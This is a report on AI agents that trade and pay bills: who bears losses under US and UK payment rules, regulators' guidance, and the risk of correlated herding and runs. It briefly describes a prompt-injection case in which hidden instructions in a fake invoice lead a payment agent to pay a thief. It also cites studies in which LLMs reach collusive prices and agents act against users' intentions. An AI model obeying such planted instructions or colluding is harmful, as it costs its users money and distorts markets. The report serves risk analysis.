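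Robinhood's test agreement instead makes testers responsible for trades placed while the approval setting isn't working. This is easier to defend for employees who volunteer to try unfinished software than for the public. The argument for making the broker pay is also much weaker when the customer connects an outside agent, because the broker didn't choose the model and can't see its reasoning.

Robinhood's test agreement also makes the user fully responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not the user intended it. But LexBlog points out that spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, is illegal because of that intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when software placed the orders. The agreement can settle whether Robinhood or the user covers the costs, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

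Disputes over malfunctions will depend heavily on logs. According to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did. Customers should keep their own copy of the logs, because otherwise the company they are in dispute with holds the only evidence.

### Was the payment authorised?

A customer might let an agent pay household bills of up to $200 from a bank account, or £200 in the UK. A plumber sends a genuine invoice. A thief then sends a copy with different bank details and hidden instructions for the agent to use them, and the agent pays the thief. The customer never saw the payment. The bank's duty to refund the payment depends mainly on whether the customer authorised it.

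**In the United States,** the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers but not businesses. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer did not benefit. A large exception applies when the consumer gave someone a card, password or other means of access. That person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are. Under the official commentary, this is true even if the person exceeds the authority they were given, for example when a relative borrows a card to buy groceries and also buys a television.

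Nobody wrote these rules with AI agents in mind, and there are at least three ways to apply them:

- The agent is the customer's tool, so the customer initiated the payment and it was authorised.
- The company that runs the agent is a person to whom the customer gave access, so the exception applies and the customer bears the loss.
- The thief initiated the payment by manipulating the agent, and the customer never gave the thief access, so the payment was unauthorised.

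The third reading is the customer's best argument. It gets some support from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has said that a password obtained by tricking a consumer doesn't fall under the exception. But here the thief tricked the software and never had the password. If there was no thief and the agent misread the account number, only the first two readings remain, and the customer would almost certainly bear the loss.

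A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses at most $50, while one whose payment counts as authorised can lose all $200. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade association for retail banks, writes that newer kinds of fraud have already exposed gaps in the act and that agents may reveal more. Its members would pay for many of the refunds, so it has an interest in how legislators fill those gaps.

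**In the UK,** the customer has two possible routes. The London think tank RUSI examines both in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* It imagines a similar case, in which a very small business has an agent that pays invoices under £1,000.

The first route is a refund for an unauthorised payment. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The payer can consent in advance and to a series of payments, so the bank will argue that the customer consented when setting up the agent. The customer will reply that they consented only to paying the plumber. If the customer is right, the bank normally has to refund the £200 by the end of the next business day, provided the customer reports the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. A customer who was grossly negligent with the login can lose the refund.

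RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from a wider freedom to choose who gets paid. An owner can apply this distinction by listing the permitted account numbers in the mandate, which is much better evidence than a mandate that says "pay my bills".

The second route is for people whom a fraudster has tricked into making a bank transfer. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse these victims if they are consumers, charities or very small businesses. The limit is £85,000, and the bank may deduct up to £100, so this customer might get back only half of the £200. The rules define the fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and RUSI notes that the rules don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives software.

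The customer could therefore fail on both routes, because the payment counts as authorised but the thief didn't deceive a person. That would be strange, because the same customer would probably have got a refund if they had read the false invoice and paid it themselves. UK banks also compare a new payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer. If the resulting warning goes only to the agent, it is unclear whether ignoring it would count against the customer.

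Overall, the UK customer has the better case. The UK rules depend on what the payer consented to, which leaves room to argue about the limits of a mandate. The US exception depends mostly on whether the customer handed over access, which they did here. If the agent had paid $200 in USDC from the customer's own wallet, there would be no bank to ask for a refund in either country.

### Where regulators stand

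The rules on refunds bind banks but don't mention AI agents, while most of what regulators have published about agents isn't binding.

In the United States, FINRA used its 2026 oversight report to warn brokers about agents that act without a "human in the loop". According to Finder's guide, it also warned that a badly chosen objective could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. These annual reports describe what FINRA's examiners have noticed and create no new duties, so brokers that have opened accounts to agents aren't breaking a FINRA rule by ignoring its later suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems.

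The SEC has said that its 2026 examinations will look at how firms supervise their use of AI, but it has not said who is liable for an agent's trades. The letter from Foster and Sherman has no legal force and had received no public reply by mid-August. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), a news article on the letter's 13 questions, reports the lawmakers' concern that platforms could avoid the normal investor protections by describing agents as third-party tools. The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal, which it withdrew in 2025, on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour.

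In October 2026, the UK's FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Later that month, the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing law applies to personal AI agents and what each regulator is working on. A November letter to ministers sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring these agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

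The most detailed text is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built its AI or bought it. A business whose agent gives financial advice or makes payments still needs authorisation, even if it is called a technology provider. The FCA's position is nearly the opposite of Robinhood's reasoning, but it concerns UK law and doesn't say that a firm must refund a bad trade. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

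| Text | Status | What it settles when an agent pays or trades wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E (US) | Binding on banks | Refunds for unauthorised transfers; how it applies to agents is open |
| Payment Services Regulations and fraud reimbursement rules (UK) | Binding on banks | Refunds for unauthorised payments and some frauds; how they apply to agents is open |
| FCA's Consumer Duty | Binding on UK financial firms | Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm |
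| FCA's November 2026 text on agents | Guidance | Firms stay responsible for the AI they use; no rule on who bears each loss |
| FINRA's oversight reports | Guidance | Risks and controls that brokers should consider |
| DRCF's joint statement | Explanation of existing law | No new rights or duties |
| Lawmakers' letter to the SEC | Questions | Nothing yet |

The FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. Banks may reach different answers, and some may treat giving an agent the account password as a breach of their terms. Before connecting an agent to an account, a customer should ask the bank in writing whether it accepts such payments and whether it would treat an agent's payment to the wrong payee as authorised.

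## When many agents react at once

Agents can do damage together even when every transaction stays within its limits and matches what the owner asked for. No one can then show that a particular transaction was wrong, which a refund claim requires. If thousands of agents read the same news story and sell the same company's shares, the price falls. The fall makes other investors sell, which pushes the price down further.

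An owner's controls can't prevent this because they cover only that owner's account, and a daily cap on purchases doesn't restrict sales.

### A hundred agents and one false report

Suppose 100 agents each hold $10,000 of shares in the same small company, and a website falsely reports that the company is insolvent. The example assumes that:

- each agent has a 10% chance of treating the report as true and selling everything;
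- every $100,000 of shares sold, valued at the starting price, lowers the price by 1% of that starting price;
- other investors have stop-loss orders on $400,000 of shares, which sell once the price is down 5%;
- brokers have lent money against another $300,000 of shares, and will sell those shares once the price is down 12%.

If the agents err independently, 10 of them sell on average, and the price falls by 1%. In about 95% of cases, between 5 and 16 sell. The chance that 50 sell and set off the stop-loss orders is practically zero.

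Now suppose all 100 use the same model with the same prompt, and always make the same decision. Nine times out of ten, nobody sells. The tenth time goes like this:

1. The agents sell $1 million of shares, and the price falls by 10%.
2. The stop-loss orders sell $400,000, and the price is down 14%.
3. The brokers sell $300,000, and the price is down 17%.

If the price later recovers fully, the agents' owners have lost about $50,000 by selling too cheaply. The other investors, who had nothing to do with the agents, have lost about $94,500.

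In both cases an average of ten agents sell, so testing agents one at a time would show the same 10% error rate and couldn't reveal whether they will fail together.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the day in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules.

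At 2:32 pm, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the investor had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades raised the trading volume, and the investor's program sold faster because it responded to volume. Meanwhile the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

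At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover even though the program continued selling for several more minutes.

The worst disruption in individual shares was still under way. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically after unusual price moves, so buyers disappeared from hundreds of shares at once. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

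The exchange's owner, CME, disputed the emphasis on a single customer's order. US prosecutors later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing deceptive orders. How the fall reinforced itself is better established than who started it.

### What carries over to language models

An AI agent could easily repeat the investor's mistake. An instruction such as "get me out of this stock today" contains no minimum price, and an agent might carry it out with a program that sells a fixed share of the trading volume.

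Buyers could also disappear when agents trade. An approval gate that blocks purchases when two price sources differ by more than 2% protects its owner from bad data. But price sources also differ in a crash, so every gate with that rule would block purchases at about the same time. If the gates still allowed sales, as they should to protect each owner, the agents' trades could only push the price down.

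A language model usually needs seconds or minutes to read the news and decide what to do, so it couldn't have taken part in those 14 seconds. A wave of selling by agents that use language models would probably take minutes or hours, which gives people more time to respond.

The amounts are also still small. By September, 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened agent accounts. If each had put in $5,000, the total would have been $750 million, less than a fifth of what the investor sold in 2010. That comparison will become outdated if many of Robinhood's 29 million customers open agent accounts too.

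Language models can all act on the same false text, a danger that had little to do with the 2010 crash. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US shares fell by about 1% within minutes and soon recovered. A good language model might notice that no other outlet had the story, while a program searching for keywords would not. But if the most popular model missed this, a very large number of agents would make the same mistake at once. Chmiel's report on ten brokers and trading platforms found that nine of their agents used Claude.

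### Experiments on herding

Economists usually define herding as ignoring one's own information to copy other people. By that definition, language models seem to herd less than people do.

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve System tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They gave several AI models a trading game that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. Traders take turns to buy an asset, sell it or do nothing. The asset will end up worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and gets a private hint about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. The price already reflects the earlier trades, so in the basic game a trader does best by following the hint.

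The professionals did so in about half of their decisions, and the models in roughly 60% to more than 90%, depending on the model. But when the researchers steered the models towards maximising profit in a version where copying others can pay, the models copied too.

This result is reassuring about one cause of bubbles, but we can learn little from it about the 100 agents and the false report, because each trader in the game has a different hint. Agents that read the same article have the same hint, so they can all sell together without copying each other.

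*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), by Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues, tested language models in a market game where people regularly create bubbles by bidding far above an asset's known value. The models kept the price close to that value, whether every trader used the same model or several models competed. Their strategies also varied less than people's. This did no harm in the game because the common strategy was good, but when a common strategy is wrong, fewer traders are willing to take the other side of a trade.

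Real models don't all act alike. In the first season of Alpha Arena, Qwen made a profit while GPT-5 lost more than half its money in the same market. But a shared prompt can make different models behave similarly. For *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock exchange and told agents to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The agents kept to these roles, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira notes that prompts can therefore produce correlated behaviour. If a broker offers every customer the same ready-made prompt, many agents could sell at once even if the customers choose different models.

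### Experiments on coordinated prices

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a different danger in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their traders were programs that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), not language models. Each program had inside knowledge of an asset's value. If one traded heavily on that knowledge, the price would reveal it and everyone's profits would shrink. Although the programs couldn't communicate, they learned to trade less and earned more than they normally would under competition.

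The researchers found two ways this could happen. In some markets, the programs responded to signs of heavy trading by trading heavily themselves, which punished whoever had started it. In others, each program tried heavy trading, lost money through bad luck, and then tried it too rarely to learn that the loss was bad luck. The researchers call this second cause "artificial stupidity", and it occurs because all the programs have the same flaw in how they learn.

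Language models can also reach high prices, at least when they set prices for sellers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far above. In either case, regulators would struggle to prove an agreement because there was none.

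These markets are much simpler than real ones. The learning programs played the same game over and over, but a real market would change before they could play that many rounds. The herding games left out stop-loss orders and forced sales, both of which caused much of the damage in the example of the 100 agents. Language models may also have been trained on descriptions of the classic experiments, which would make the models look more rational than they are.

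Breeden said that the Bank of England was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to learn which design features lead agents to herd. The project, called Logos, runs language-model agents in a simulated market. She gave no results in her speech.

### What the authorities have seen and what they fear

Four official assessments from 2026 deal with these risks. Breeden gave her speech in June. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a consultation that month, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a speech on how AI could affect financial stability (2026). The Bank of England published its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) ten days later.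 The committee watches for threats to the UK's financial system.

| Assessment | What it reports as happening | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Breeden | Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research | Agents respond alike to the same trigger and make price swings worse |
| FSB | Financial firms use agents for fraud detection and customer service | More autonomous AI amplifies risks, and markets move together more |
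| Barr | Banks find agents trying to act in customers' accounts without being able to verify consent | Traders who rely on a few models react alike, and agents speed up bank runs |
| Bank of England | Hedge funds and leveraged funds made falls in share prices worse; recent incidents showed that agents are hard to control | Agents act against their users' intentions, and one weakness disrupts many firms |

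None of the four attributes a market fall to language-model agents. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. He warned that traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data might react similarly to new information, and that a shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt the whole market.

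Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the people surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a risk. They cited cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint, so the figure doesn't measure concern about agents that trade alike.

The Bank of England's record has the best evidence that automatic selling spreads. Leveraged exchange-traded funds made recent falls in South Korean share prices worse. These funds promise a multiple of the shares' daily return. A fund that promises double and has $100 million of investors' money must hold $200 million of shares. If prices fall by 5%, it has $190 million of shares and $90 million of investors' money, so it must sell $10 million of shares to get back to double. Every such fund has to sell on the same day. In the South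 Korean case, the effect on other markets was limited and did not require AI.

The FSB proposes 12 non-binding practices for the boards and managers of financial firms. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards against the risks of AI, including agents. Investment Executive's *Go ahead, embrace AI, responsibly* lists greater market correlation among the risks the FSB identified. The Bank of Japan (2026) announced the final version in October.

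In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the list of risks "comprehensive at the level of the individual institution". Such practices can address herding only at that level, because a firm can govern its own AI well and still not know how many competitors use the same model.

### Deposit runs

Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a healthy bank can't repay everyone at once. If enough customers withdraw their money, the bank has to sell assets quickly and may fail. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes Barr's warning that agents could move deposits by themselves in response to a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, causing runs "that unfold in minutes".

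The speed of withdrawals matters even if the total stays the same. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits and $1.5 billion in cash, and can raise another $500 million an hour. If worried customers withdraw $2 billion over an eight-hour day, the bank can pay them all. If agents withdraw the same amount in ten minutes, the bank runs out of cash.

Bank runs can already happen fast without agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning. Most of that money was above the $250,000 that US deposit insurance covers. A household with $5,000 in an insured account has much less reason to withdraw it in a run, and a well-designed agent should consider the insurance. An agent that looks only for the highest interest rate might move the money anyway.

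Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make such runs unlikely any time soon. This is compatible with Barr's view, because he described what agents could do once many people use them. His only observation was that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts. This shows that some customers, or thieves, are already trying to use agents for banking, but not that a rumour has led to any withdrawals.

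Barr recommends strict authentication, proof of consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. These would help a bank refuse an impostor, but they wouldn't stop a run by genuine customers' agents, because a bank has to pay a customer who validly asks for their money. A daily limit on transfers by agents would slow the outflow, but it would be better to set it in advance, because introducing one during a run could frighten the bank's other customers.

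### Forced sales on blockchains

In the example of the lending program and the false news story, a single AI-generated rating led to a chain of automatic collateral sales. Many agents selling the same token could start such a chain directly.

The damage depends on how strongly each fall causes the next. Suppose every fall of 1% forces sales that lower the price by another *m*%. An initial fall of 6% then grows to:

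6% × (1 + *m* + *m*² + ...) = 6% / (1 − *m*)

The total fall is 12% when *m* is 0.5 and 30% when *m* is 0.8. If *m* reaches 1, the formula gives no finite total, and the selling continues until the collateral runs out or new buyers arrive. Agents that give their owners similar advice about how much to borrow would raise *m*, because more loans would reach their limits at the same price.

Crypto markets trade around the clock, and no exchange can halt them all. On 12 March 2020, the price of ether fell by more than a third, and the Ethereum network became so busy that many bots couldn't bid in auctions of collateral held by MakerDAO, a lending program. A few bidders got ether for practically nothing, and borrowers lost about $8 million of collateral. In October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, crypto exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions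 in about a day.

Some lending programs have a pause control, but it stops forced sales only on that program, and lenders may not get their money back if the price keeps falling. A pause that also blocks repayments is worse, because borrowers can't save their collateral. The company that orders transactions on a smaller blockchain might be able to stop the whole network, but the same token would keep trading elsewhere.

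An owner therefore has to leave more room for a fall than they would with shares. If the limit on a loan is 80% of the token's value, a borrower who owes $5,000 against $10,000 of the token reaches it when the price falls by 37.5%, while one who owes $7,500 reaches it after a fall of just over 6%.

### What one firm can do

**Using different models can reduce the risk.** Suppose the 100 agents are split evenly between four models, each with an independent 10% chance of treating the false report as true. At least two models must make this mistake to trigger the stop-loss orders. The chance of that is about 5%, compared with 10% if all the agents use the same model. The 17% fall requires all four models to be wrong, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

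With only two models, either one can set off the stop-loss orders alone. This raises the chance of that happening to 19%, though the usual fall is 9% instead of 17%. Real models also aren't independent, because they learn from much of the same text and may read the same false article. Requiring a second, independent news source before a large sale addresses the cause more directly.

**Brokers should stagger the times at which agents run.** If a broker runs 5,000 customers' agents at 9:35 each morning and each sells $200 of a share, $1 million of orders arrives almost at once. If each agent instead starts at a random time within an hour, orders average about $16,700 a minute. The broker should delay running the model, not orders that customers have already given. It should also draw new times every day so that the same customers aren't always last.

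During market stress, a firm can cap its agents' combined sales at, say, 5% of the volume traded by everyone else. Excluding the firm's own trades keeps its sales from raising the cap, which avoids the feedback loop of 2010. After a steep fall, the agents could wait for their owners' approval before selling more. The owners must still be able to sell by hand, because the bad news behind the fall may be true.

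Firms have a reason to avoid such a cap. If one firm's agents sell slowly while its competitors' agents sell immediately, that firm's customers get the worst prices.

A firm can measure how alike its agents are by recording the share that sell each day. With *n* agents that each sell on a fraction *p* of days, the variance of that share is:

*p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents. If 100 independent agents each sell on 10% of days, the share selling on a given day has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the firm measures a standard deviation of 20 points instead, *ρ* is about 0.44. Some of this correlation is harmless, since agents should react alike to true and important news. The firm should therefore also compare the largest likely sale with the amount that normally trades in an hour.

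### What only an exchange or an authority can do

A firm's kill switch stops only its own agents, and its managers can't see what other firms' agents are about to do. An exchange receives orders from many firms and can pause trading for all of them. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. After the flash crash, regulators also introduced price limits for individual shares.

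Breeden doubts that people can oversee every action an agent takes. She suggested that simulation research could explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would let authorities restrict or halt all trading when malfunctioning AI causes a crash. She also suggested studying whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that halts can work, but China's experience in January 2016 suggests they can also backfire. China's new circuit breaker paused trading after a fall of 5% and ended it for the day after 7%. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The breaker ended trading early on two of its first four days, and the authorities suspended it. Agents could make such a rush worse, since each could easily calculate how close the market was to the threshold.

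Authorities can also collect information that competitors wouldn't share. From March 2027, aligned rules will require UK financial firms to report the outside suppliers they depend on. The Bank of England expects this to help identify concentrations. A list of suppliers won't show which prompts or news sources the firms' agents use, so authorities could spot a shared provider more easily than they could tell whether agents would react the same way. In a deposit run, a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash, and may need to do so at night or at a weekend if agents move money then.

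A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to build than an ordinary trading halt because exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. An order from a customer's own agent can look as if the customer typed it. The switch would also stop any agents that were buying, and in 2010 the price of many shares collapsed because automated buyers had stopped trading.
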